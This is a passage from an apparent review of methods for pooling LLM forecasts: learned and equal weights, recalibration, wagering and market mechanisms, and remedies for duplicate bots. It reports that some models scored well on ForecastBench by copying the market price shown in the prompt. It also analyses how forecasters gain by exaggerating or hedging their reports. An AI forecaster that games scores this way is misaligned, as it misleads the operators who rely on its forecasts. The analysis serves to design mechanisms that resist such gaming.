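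The training halves contained between about 500 and 1,480 questions, which is a long record for AI forecasting. According to the formula from the economic literature, learned weights for two similar forecasters start to beat equal weights after a few hundred independent questions, so they should do better here if the two members of a pair differ at all. Larger pools have more coefficients to estimate, and adding members beyond two helped little. Some pool of weaker models matched the strongest model in 11 groups with two members, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

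The group counts also benefit from hindsight, because Peng and colleagues picked the best pair in each group by its score on the test half. With up to 136 pairs to choose from, one will often look good by chance. A user would have to pick the pair using the training half, and Peng and colleagues don't report how well that would have worked. The share of all pairs, 28.1%, avoids this problem but has a smaller bias in the other direction, because the strongest model is also the one with the best test score and may have been a little lucky.

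In a stricter version of the test that required at least 4,000 shared questions, the learned linear rule matched the strongest model in 67% of 97 pairs, compared with 12% for the simple mean. Longer records may have made the weights more accurate, but the requirement also left out the newest models. In all nine of the resulting groups, the best pair's coefficients added up to less than 0.8, so these groups depended heavily on recalibration.

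Learned linear pooling also did particularly well on finance questions, where the strongest model's Brier score was between 0.210 and 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. A learned pool can easily match the best model when no model forecasts well. Weaker pairs had more trouble matching the strongest model on politics questions, where it scored between 0.075 and 0.111.

### Repeated runs and a supervisor

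Results from the AIA Forecaster, which Rohan Alur and colleagues presented in 2025, are less encouraging for learned weights. The system runs the same forecasting agent several times on each question, and the team found it hard to improve on a simple mean of the runs with minor changes to the averaging rule.

Runs of the same system differ only by chance, so they have the same expected error and the same correlation with one another. Equal weights are therefore optimal, and a track record can't identify a better run because no run is consistently better. This supports equal weighting among copies of one system, but it has no bearing on weights for different models.

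A supervisor agent that reconciles conflicting forecasts did improve on the mean. Such an agent can look into why two runs disagree, whereas a weighting rule uses only the numbers. If one run has misread the question and the other hasn't, a weighted average will fall between their forecasts, but a supervisor may spot the mistake.

The complete system, which also recalibrates its forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. But those questions had already resolved, so search tools could find articles that gave away the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that this affected 1.65% of search results. A live test covered 64 markets, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market prices.

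### Pooling against the best single model

In a 2026 tournament on the prospects of new business ventures, pools of LLMs rarely beat the best single model, whereas in the spring results at Metaculus, small teams scored better than the top bot. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two comparisons chose the single model differently. Metaculus identified its top bot before the test questions, as a user would have to do. The venture tournament's best model was the one that scored highest on the questions themselves, which a user could not have known in advance.

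An equal-weight pool is most likely to beat its best member when the members are about equally good and make different mistakes. If one model is far ahead, the pool gives too much weight to the others, and even a short track record should be enough to identify the best model.

### A model's record and its contribution

A good record does not guarantee that a forecaster will improve the pool. Aitchison and colleagues tested this with five models on 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus's second-quarter 2025 tournament. Four were the general-purpose LLMs Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, and the fifth was a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting. The researchers scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with at most three from any one model.

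The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Aitchison and colleagues then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it.

| Model removed | Drop in the best possible score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained in forecasting | about 0.6 points |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 points |

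(The scale is Metaculus's baseline score, on which always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.)

Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but it mattered most because its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. The forecasts of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were so alike that either model could replace the other. Weights based on each model's own score would not have reflected this, since the five scores were within a few points of each other. The drop in score is similar to the contribution scores that worked well for human forecasters.

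The evidence is thin, however. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, and they report no confidence intervals. They treat the order of the contributions as more reliable than the sizes. The 1.7 points correspond to about 1.2 on the head-to-head scale, nearly the same as the spring gap between bots and professionals that Metaculus could not distinguish from zero. The noise is probably smaller here, because two pools that share most of their members should differ less from question to question. All four researchers work at Mantic, a company whose bot competes in the Metaculus tournaments. There is some independent support from the maker of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, who also included Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others.

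Differences like these may become harder to find. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Younes Jeddi and colleagues, who found that the more accurate an LLM's forecasts are, the more closely they follow those of human crowds. If all good models move toward the same forecasts, adding another one to a pool helps less, and the choice of weights matters less.

Igor Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) is the strongest evidence for more elaborate learned rules. As Peng and colleagues summarise it, Douven combined forecasts from fifteen LLMs, and rules learned by logistic regression and by neural networks beat both the individual models and the classical ways of pooling. Disagreement among the models was an important source of the gain. Logistic regression can rescale the models' log-odds, and usually also shifts them all up or down, so it recalibrates the forecasts as well as weighting them.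 A neural network can also give a model more weight in some situations than in others. The results therefore don't show how much a user would gain from fixed weights alone.

### Selection, weights and recalibration

The evidence for selection is the strongest of the three. Metaculus chose its teams in advance, using separate questions, and the small teams clearly beat the crowd in two consecutive seasons. Selecting a team of ten is a form of weighting, since each chosen bot gets a weight of 0.1 and the rest get 0. The cutoff doesn't need to be exact, because teams of two to ten bots worked about equally well.

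The evidence for recalibration is also fairly good, and recalibration explains some of the gains that seem to come from weighting. Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 and improved their Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016. Perfect weights improved on equal weights by only 0.0005 and 0.0077 in the two cases worked through earlier. A correction for bias may not stay useful, though, since the newest models on ForecastBench hardly needed the downward adjustment that helped the older ones so much.

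The best available estimate of the effect of unequal weights alone probably comes from the log-odds pools of Peng and colleagues, which learned weights but could not lower every forecast. Learned weights beat equal weights for 77% of pairs, but they raised the share that matched the strongest model only from 4.6% to 7.5%. Even this gain includes some recalibration, because the coefficients could still make the pool more or less extreme. Each pair also had at least 500 resolved questions, and few AI forecasters build up that record before a newer model replaces them.

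## Can AI agents find the right weights by betting against each other?

Betting can set an AI agent's influence without an operator having to estimate it. Agents that win have more money to bet on later questions, which gives them *earned weight* that builds up over time. An agent can also bet more on a question where it expects to do better than the others, which gives it more *staked weight* on that question. In experiments with LLM agents, staked weight clearly beat equal averaging when some agents had information that others lacked. The case for earned weight is weaker because none of the experiments compared letting wealth accumulate with weighting agents equally or resetting their wealth.

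### Ten copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a market among ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Each question offered one true and one false answer from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Every copy began with $100 and carried its winnings and losses across 50 questions, and the researchers repeated the run five times. On each question, the copies took three turns each, in random order, trading with an automated market maker that used Hanson's logarithmic rule. At each turn, a copy saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence c. If c was above the answer's price m, the copy spent a fraction c − m of its wealth on that answer.

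This rule favours whoever trades first. With Begin and colleagues' settings, a copy with $100 and a confidence of 0.95 moves the price from 0.50 to 0.68. A second copy that agrees moves it only to 0.76. If they are right, the first makes about $31 and the second about $10. The copies are all the same model, so differences in their wealth come from the trading order and random variation in their answers. The experiment therefore can't show the main benefit of earned weight, which is finding the better forecasters.

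To measure shared errors, Begin and colleagues marked each copy's 50 answers right or wrong and correlated the results for every pair of copies. The mean correlation was 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters by the effective-number formula. Adding copies didn't improve accuracy. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right on 66.0% to 69.6% of questions, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone.

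It is safer to conclude that the ten-agent market added nothing measurable than that it fails to match a single agent, as Begin and colleagues conclude, because the gap is within the noise. Their figures for ten honest copies are 67.6%, 68.0% and 70.4% in different parts of the paper, each with a margin of error of 3 to 6 points. A debate, in which the agents read one another's arguments before answering, reached 74.0% in a group of nine honest agents and one that argued for the wrong answer. The paper gives no figure for a simple majority vote of the ten copies, so we can't tell whether the market wasted information or had none to gain.

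An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025), reports that trading among LLM agents raised accuracy by up to 10% over "single-shot baselines". That comparison also does not show whether a vote would have done as well.

### Does preference training make crowds worse?

Begin and colleagues trace the shared errors to *direct preference optimization*, a training step that teaches a model to favour the better-liked of two answers. They compared models from just before and just after this step.

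| Model | Error correlation, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, trained at Princeton | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54.3% → 58.8% |

The Princeton comparison is the weakest of the three because a model that is right 54.3% of the time on questions with two options is mostly guessing, and random guesses have uncorrelated errors. The two Tulu comparisons are better evidence that preference training makes copies of a model err together.

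The training doesn't necessarily make a pool less accurate. If a model always gave the same answer to a question, its copies' errors would have a correlation of 1, and a vote among them would be no more accurate than a single copy. The larger Tulu model became about ten points more accurate with the training, a bigger improvement than Begin and colleagues got from adding or varying honest agents. They also found that lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes a model's answers less random, raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85 and left accuracy about the same.

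Mixing models reduces shared errors more reliably. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models of similar size, the mean correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. The market was 73.2% accurate with roles and 70.4% accurate without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

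### Paying agents to stake what they know

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, test staked weight directly. In their mechanism, WALLA, each agent reports a probability and a stake, and the pool is the average of the probabilities weighted by the stakes. When the question resolves, each agent receives

**payout = w × (s − b − w/2)**

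where w is its stake, s is its score (one minus its Brier score), and b is the average score of the other agents, weighted by their stakes. Suppose that forecasters A, B and C stake 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on question 1, and the event happens.

| | Probability | Stake | Score | Others' average score | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.675 | +0.037 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.810 | −0.002 |
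| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.920 | −0.046 |

The pool's forecast is 0.625, compared with 0.567 with equal weights. The payouts add up to −0.011, so the operator makes a small profit here. The operator loses money on other questions, but never more than 0.5 per question with these settings, however many agents take part.

An agent's own forecast affects its payout only through s, which is a proper score, so reporting its true belief gives it the best expected payout, whatever the others do and whatever it has staked. If it expects to beat the others' average by d, its expected payout is wd − w²/2, which is highest when it stakes w = d. An agent that expects no advantage should stake nothing, which removes it from the pool. Under an older mechanism by Nicolas Lambert and colleagues, an agent with any expected advantage should stake as much as the rules allow, so you can't tell from its stake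 how large the advantage is.

The formula has a loophole. Because a pooled forecast has a better Brier score than its members' average, an agent can report the weighted average of the others' forecasts, stake a little and be sure of a profit whenever the others disagree with each other. Luo and colleagues close the loophole in a second version, where b is the score of the others' pooled forecast, but in that version an agent can sometimes gain when a rival's forecast improves.

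Stakes can be wrong even when agents report truthfully, because d is only the agent's own estimate. A model that forecasts 0.95 has, by its own estimate, an expected Brier score of 0.0475. If it is right only 70% of the time, its actual average is 0.2725, and it will stake far too much. Luo and colleagues therefore train the stakes on results. For each model, a small neural network reads the model's internal state after it processes the question, and outputs a stake. Training moves that stake toward the one that would have earned the highest payout, which each agent can calculate afterward from its own payout. The forecasting model doesn't change. These stakes also depend on a track record, but one that distinguishes between kinds of question.

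### Where the stakes helped

Luo and colleagues used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. The table gives the accuracy of the first version of WALLA.

| Test | Equal weights | Staked weights | Best single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one model, only one with the relevant research abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.6% (the one with the abstract) |
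| Four models, medical exam questions | 76.5% | 81.2% | 79.8% |
| Four models, general knowledge | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Four models, science questions, stakes learned on general knowledge | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

The first test gives the strongest evidence for staked weight. The abstract went to a random copy on each question, so no copy had a better record than another, and earned weights would have been about equal. The network learned to stake a lot when it had the abstract and almost nothing otherwise. With eight copies instead of four, equal averaging fell to 67.2% while staked weights stayed at 87.1%.

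In the other three tests, all the models saw the same questions with no extra material, and the staked pool beat equal weights by 1.6 to 4.7 points. It beat the best single model only on the medical exam, where it led by 1.4 points. A user who had picked the best model by its record would have done about as well. Luo and colleagues did not test fixed weights based on past accuracy, which would have separated the effect of a model's general record from that of adjusting its stake to each question.

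Weighting each model by its own confidence did about as well as the learned stakes on general knowledge (86.6% against 86.8%). On the medical exam it did worse than equal weights, because some weaker models were overconfident. It also did badly on synthetic forecasting questions where the evidence often moves the correct probability closer to even. When only one of four copies of a model had the evidence, that copy was often the least confident. The average distance from the correct probabilities was 0.44 with confidence weights, 0.33 with equal weights and 0.09 with learned stakes.

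In the experiments, winnings don't carry over from one question to the next. According to Luo and colleagues, honest agents that reinvest their payouts under a simplified version of Lambert's mechanism would in theory end up with multiplicative weights. But WALLA's payouts would be a poor record of skill. On the medical exam, adding them up would have ranked BioMistral above Gemma 2, even though Gemma 2 was right 62.9% of the time and BioMistral 47.5%. Gemma 2 lost more per question (0.0093 against 0.0054) because it staked about twice as much in a field where two other models were better.

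### Does a bigger bet mean a better forecast?

WALLA needs access to a model's internal state, which the developers of commercial models don't usually provide. The alternative is to ask the model how much to bet. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested this in a preregistered pilot. Six LLMs answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, predicted whether each answer would be correct. In one condition they said only yes or no. In the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 imaginary coins at even odds, starting with a million. Each condition had 5,400 predictions over nine runs.

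Betting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The size of the bet was more informative.

| Coins staked | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Part of this pattern probably comes from timing. Each run had four rounds of 150 bets, and a predictor's bets in a round could not add up to more than its balance. That limited the average bet to about 6,700 coins in the first round. By the last round, balances had grown to 4.3 million on average, which raised the limit to about 28,700. Accuracy rose over the same rounds from 75.3% to 87.2%, so large bets would have been more accurate than small ones even if the predictors had sized their bets at random within each round. The largest bets were more accurate than any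 round's average, so bet sizes still seem to contain some information about individual questions.

Much of the improvement between rounds may have come from learning which models were weak. Two of the six got only 22% and 38% of the questions right, and the other four got at least 90%. Someone who used only these track records, always predicting "wrong" for the two weak models and "correct" for the rest, would have been right 86.2% of the time, about as often as the betting predictors in their last round.

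The pilot doesn't show what betting adds to a stated probability, because the comparison group gave only yes or no. The predictors also bet alone, and Todasco did not pool their forecasts. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives a reason to prefer a stated probability to a bet. When researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, the models' stated confidence predicted accuracy as well as before, but the models declined to answer less often than that confidence warranted. An operator could ask for the probability and calculate the stake itself.

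Bet sizes can also reflect an agent's betting style more than its knowledge. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok bet on the tournament's 104 matches. They mostly picked the same teams, yet their returns ranged from −18.1% for Claude to +10.3% for Grok, mainly because of how much they staked and whether they took account of the odds. Gemini staked the most, $8,660 over 103 bets, but had the worst Brier score, so a pool weighted by stakes would have given the least accurate forecaster the most influence.

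### Wealth in a market of Claude agents

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tests earned weight most directly. The agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and bet on which of the eight possible results three fair coin flips had produced. The market was *parimutuel*, like betting at a racetrack. All the bets went into one pot, and the agents that had bet on the actual result split the pot in proportion to their bets on that result.

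Qian predicted that the gap between two agents' rates of wealth growth would equal the gap in how much information they had about the coins. Across four arrangements, the largest error was 0.046 nats, just under the 0.05 limit Qian set beforehand. The test is less demanding than it sounds, because Qian calculated both gaps from the same stated probabilities, and the gaps are equal by definition when those probabilities are exactly right. The result mainly shows that Claude gives nearly correct probabilities when a prompt states exactly how reliable each signal is.

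Qian then ran live markets of 40 rounds, five times each. In one of them, three agents saw the same coin through sensors that were wrong 0%, 10% and 25% of the time. The agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9% of the money in every run. This matches the theory. The perfect sensor gives 0.325 nats more information per round than the next best, so after 40 rounds of Kelly betting its owner should have about 440,000 times as much money as the runner-up. Giving that agent nearly all the weight is correct here because the other two add no information.

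In the other market, two agents saw the same signal and should have ended equally rich. They did in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents tended to stake everything on one state, so a single unlucky bet could permanently ruin one of two equally good forecasters. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes the same danger in theory. Winnings compound, so bold bettors who have been lucky can become very rich for a while and pull the price away from the plain average. Qian mentions two possible remedies, a minimum level of wealth and betting only part of the Kelly amount, but did not test either.

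*Economy of Minds* (2026) studies a market for tasks in which LLM agents bid for the right to act and are selected by wealth. Agents that bid more than they can expect to earn eventually go bankrupt and leave. The proof of this result assumes that payoffs don't change over time.

### What weights alone cannot recover

Qian's coins show the same limit of the linear pool as Neyman's monster under the bed. Three agents who each see a different coin all give the true state a probability of ¼, so any weighted average of their forecasts does too, even though their signals together identify the state. In another test, two signals were uninformative separately but determined the answer together. A Claude instance that saw both recovered 0.621 of the 0.693 nats available, while a weighted average of the two separate forecasts would have recovered nothing.

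A market can get past this limit if traders learn from one another's trades. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 3,500 markets with three LLM traders each, using eight models available in January 2026. Traders bet on whether a company's profit would pass a threshold, which depended on three signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. Every trader started every market with £1,000, so past winnings gave no trader extra weight. The table compares the median closing price with the equal average of what the traders should have believed before anyone traded.

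| "Yes" requires | Actual signals | Each trader sees | Average starting belief in the right answer | Median closing price of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two yeses | Three yeses | Its own signal | 0.75 | almost 1 |
| Three yeses | Two yeses | Its own signal | 0.83 | almost 1 |
| Three yeses | Three yeses | Its own signal | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Exactly two yeses | Three yeses | The other two signals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

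In the third row, all three traders start with the same belief, so no choice of weights could move the pool from 0.25. The price reached 0.73 because traders worked out what the others knew from how they had traded. In the hardest case, where the reasoning needs more steps, trading did not improve on the plain average. Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier cases. In the hardest case they did no better, but they were less often confidently wrong.

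In a minority of markets, the price ended close to certainty on the wrong answer. The medians don't show these failures, but they made the average log loss poor in all four cases. More capable models had fewer of them and earned more money, so carrying wealth over between markets might have moved weight toward the better forecasters, though Galanis did not test this.

### The missing comparison

Only Luo and colleagues, among the studies here, compare bet-based weights with an equal-weight pool, and their agents don't keep their winnings. Qian lets wealth accumulate, as do Begin and colleagues, but neither study reports an equal-weight pool of the same agents' forecasts or gives any wealth back to the losers. The gains over equal weights therefore all come from weighting agents by how much they stake, and the largest come from agents that recognise when they have been given better information.

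An operator could test earned weight without a live market by keeping imaginary balances for the ForecastBench forecasters that Peng and colleagues studied. The operator would go through the forecasters' shared questions in date order and score the equal-weight, wealth-weighted and re-endowed pools on the same probabilities.

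## What happens when forecasters copy each other or play for weight?

All the weighting rules so far take a forecaster's record at face value. But two bots with good records may be the same model under two names, and a bot may have earned its record by repeating a market price. Once weight or prize money depends on the record, forecasters also have a reason to report forecasts they don't believe.

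### Eight entries from one model

Suppose ten bots enter a pool. Eight run model X and always give identical forecasts, while the other two, Y and Z, are independent. On one question the X bots give 0.9, Y gives 0.4 and Z gives 0.3. Equal weighting gives X 80% of the weight, and the pooled forecast is 0.79. Counting X once would make it 0.53.

If the three models are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the ten-bot pool has 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66 times the squared error of a single bot. Counting X once would halve that to 0.33. With an error correlation of 0.5 between models, these ratios rise to 0.83 and 0.67.

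A Kelly market that grants $100 to every bot also starts with X at 80%. X's lead over Y is then 8 to 1, or ln 8 = 2.1 nats. If X loses 0.05 nats more per question than Y, the lead disappears after about 42 questions. If the two are equally good, it has no tendency to shrink. Granting $100 to each *owner* solves the problem. Each X bot then starts with $12.50, and because identical bots gain and lose in the same proportion, together they behave like one bot with $100.

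Re-endowment can undo this. Under the fixed-share rule with a = 0.01, the X bots together receive 0.8% of the total weight after every question, while Y and Z receive 0.1% each. If the models are equally good, X's weight drifts toward 80% wherever it started. If the operator starts X at one third, its weight reaches about 63% after 100 questions, ignoring luck. Re-endowment does less harm when X is bad. If X loses 0.1 nats more per question than Y and Z, its weight settles at about 8%, compared with 3% if the operator divides the redistributed weight equally among models. Entering a hundred copies would raise X's weight only to about 10%, because X can receive at most 1% of the total weight after each question.

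Tournament organisers already limit entries by owner. Metaculus disqualifies anyone who enters a competition more than once, including under different identities, and its *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows one prize-eligible bot per user. These rules govern prizes, not weight in a pool. Two bots from one company, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, finished in the top ten of the spring 2026 tournament, so an equal-weight pool of those ten would give that company a fifth of the weight. Limits on owners also don't stop two unrelated people from entering bots built on the same model.

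### Grouping by model family

An operator can instead average the bots within each model family and then weight the families, so that extra copies have no effect. If the weights come from wealth, the bots in each family share one balance.

Giving each family equal weight goes slightly too far when the bots in a family differ. Suppose that ten equally accurate bots include eight from one family and one from each of two others, with the error correlations that Begin and colleagues measured (0.68 within a family and 0.40 between families). The weights that minimize squared error then give the family of eight about 48%. Weighting the three families equally (33% each) raises squared error 2.5% above that minimum, while weighting the ten bots equally raises it 11%. Grouping by family is therefore a good approximation even for bots that aren't exact copies.

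Deciding what counts as a family is harder. The ten most successful bots in the spring survey all used GPT-5 models, so grouping by underlying model would put them in one family, even though they differ in how they search and which other models they consult. Grouping bots whose forecasts barely differ is probably better, and an operator can check for this before any question resolves.

### The copier line

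A bot can also copy a market price, and this became the subject of a public dispute over ForecastBench in 2026. On the benchmark's main leaderboard, prompts for market questions include the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several models simply repeated that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. It ranked first on the market questions, ahead of newer models.

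In April 2026 Good Judgment accused some AI systems of "copying the answer key". In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that a system from the company Cassi had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI to do so. Good Judgment objected that nobody had checked for copying. It cited a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

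Dominus then calculated that a forecaster submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index in August 2026. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher. Cassi was 5.67 points above this *copier line* and the superforecasters were 4.67 above it. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 on the same questions without the price, barely better than always answering 0.5, and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying the price exactly.

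Dominus's main result is that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown and none did demonstrably better. That is too harsh, because the forecasters were scored against the price on the due date, which was ten days fresher than the one in the prompt. The fresher price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the displayed one 0.084, so even a forecaster that copied the displayed price exactly would be expected to fall short. Dominus also leaves Cassi's p-value of 0.004 uncorrected because the institute had named Cassi beforehand. But the institute named Cassi because it ranked high on many of the same questions, so the p-value is probably too low.

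The institute claimed less than the dispute suggests. In its July announcement, it warned that the confidence intervals overlap and that the results fit parity better than superiority, and it promised a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. It had also disclosed the copying and kept a separate leaderboard for models that don't see the market price. A forecast close to that price doesn't prove copying. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and half of the market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, where most sensible forecasts would be close together.

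### Why a copier adds nothing

Suppose a market price is 0.6 and an independent forecaster gives 0.9, so their average is 0.75. Adding a forecaster who copies the market price lowers the average to 0.70, and with eight copiers in total it falls to 0.63. The copiers add no new information but give the price more weight.

A copier who makes small random changes to the price still gets no weight. If the copier's error is the price's error plus unrelated noise with variance τ², then the copier's error variance exceeds the price's by τ², and D, the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, is also τ². The formula for the best two-forecaster weights then gives the price τ²/τ² = 1 and the copier 0. The copier may still beat most of the other forecasters on Brier score, because the price does.

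Subtracting the price's score doesn't expose a copier either. On a shared set of questions, the price's average Brier score is the same for everyone, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. Vaticinus Research (2026) makes this point in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* and instead fits a formula that predicts outcomes from the price, adds a model's forecast, and records how much the log loss improves. Over 370,972 resolved forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds, the improvement averaged about 0.001 nats, and it didn't grow between 2024 and 2026. For human superforecasters it was about 0.09 nats, though that figure comes from 23 people in a single round. Vaticinus Research develops its own forecasting systems, and the systems outside teams submitted to the benchmark did slightly better than the models the benchmark ran itself.

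Information added is too noisy a measure to set individual weights. When the researchers split a round's questions in half, forecasters ranked similarly in both halves on Brier score (a reliability of 0.87), but their rankings on information added were almost unrelated (0.09). An operator could still use information added to decide whether bots as a group deserve much weight beside a market price.

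On questions from liquid markets, the system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did slightly worse than the market, but a pool of the system and the market did better than the market alone. A leaderboard could rank this system below one that copies the market, even though the copier would be less useful to the pool.

Hiding the price is the obvious remedy. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the platform often hides its crowd forecast when a question opens, and may count forecasts made in that period more heavily. Metaculus also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots in its spring 2026 tournament. But an operator can hide only the forecasts it controls, and a bot with search tools can look up Polymarket. Where a public price exists, the operator can include it in the pool once, with its own weight, and judge bots by what they add to it.

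### Exaggerating to win

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but those who want to finish first can do better by misreporting. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who put an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the 0.8 forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it believes has a 20% chance. If it reports 0.95 instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which it believes has an 80% chance. Misreporting worsens its expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825 and gives the pool a worse forecast.

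The winner of a 2017 contest on US college basketball, run by the data-science platform Kaggle, said he had modelled what his competitors would submit and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

A strong forecaster may have the opposite incentive, to hedge toward 0.5. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) studies a contest in which one forecaster knows the true probabilities and its rivals know nothing and answer 0.5. Suppose there are 32 questions, each with a favourite that the leader knows is 90% likely. If the leader always reports 0.9, it loses when ten or more favourites fail. If it always reports 0.7, it loses only when thirteen or more fail. Hedging cuts its chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. That is a trivial gain for the leader, but its expected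 Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. Asking more questions doesn't remove the incentive. Monroe and colleagues do find that two contestants will be roughly honest when neither is sure who is better, which probably describes the top of most bot leaderboards.

Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score and pays nothing for negative totals, which slightly rewards gambling. For example, a forecaster with an expected total of zero who takes an even bet on gaining or losing 50 points has an expected squared total of 1,250. But the winning bot in spring 2026 had 5,442 points, or about 30 million when squared, so the gamble would earn almost nothing. Metaculus says that forecasters near zero might win "a tiny bit of money" by exaggerating and can safely ignore the possibility.

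Multiplicative weights can also reward exaggeration, though less obviously. Suppose the pool uses log loss with a learning rate of 1 and stands at 0.5, and a forecaster with a small weight believes 0.7. Reporting 0.7 multiplies its weight by 1.4 if the event happens and by 0.6 if it doesn't, an average gain of 16%. Reporting 1 increases its weight by 40% on average, but with a 30% chance of losing all of it. Honest reporting maximises the expected *logarithm* of the weight, not the expected weight. A bot maker paid in proportion to weight would therefore earn more on average by exaggerating, and one with many bots could spread the risk. Operators can avoid this by keeping pay separate from weight.

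### Lotteries that restore honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has only a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must lead to the same result. Their solution is a lottery called ELF. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins the prize for a question with probability

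**1/n + (1/n) × (sᵢ − average score of the others)**

where s is one minus the Brier score. On question 1 of the running example, A, B and C score 0.96, 0.84 and 0.51, so their chances of winning are 43%, 37% and 20%. As with WALLA's payouts, a forecaster's own report counts only through its proper score, so honesty is best.

The drawback is that winning depends heavily on luck. The formula never gives any of the n forecasters more than a 2/n chance, so the best of 274 bots would win less than 1% of the time. Averaging the chances over many questions doesn't raise that limit. A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win. The proof that forecasters do best by reporting honestly then requires that learning about one question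 wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about another.

These lotteries may need a very large number of questions. According to Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, that number grows like n log n, while an ordinary contest among honest forecasters needs a number that grows only like log n. They know of no significant competition that has used the lotteries. Their own mechanism involves no randomness and scores each forecaster against the best combination of the *other* forecasters' answers, chosen after the outcomes are known. In tests on real forecasts, it predicted forecasters' later performance better than ordinary scores did, though they don't prove that it makes honesty optimal. It also seems vulnerable to duplicates, because an operator who didn't remove them would score each copy partly against the other copies.

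A pool operator often doesn't need a single winner, so it can divide the prize money in proportion to the winning chances that ELF assigns. This removes the lottery and keeps honesty optimal for anyone who wants the highest expected payment. But the formula starts each forecaster at a share of 1/n, so the operator should pay per owner. Otherwise, someone who enters eight copies of a forecaster would collect eight basic shares.

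### Influence that forecasters must earn

Losing a prize won't deter an attacker who wants the pool to be wrong, perhaps to profit from a bet elsewhere. In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed a defence for recommender systems, which suggest products based on users' ratings. Their *influence limiter* caps each rater's effect on a recommendation according to the reputation that rater has earned. *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets* (Kutty and Sami, 2011) extends the idea to forecasts in which some contributors are honest and an attacker controls the rest.

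Contributors report one after another. Each has a reputation r, which can be negative, and an influence of

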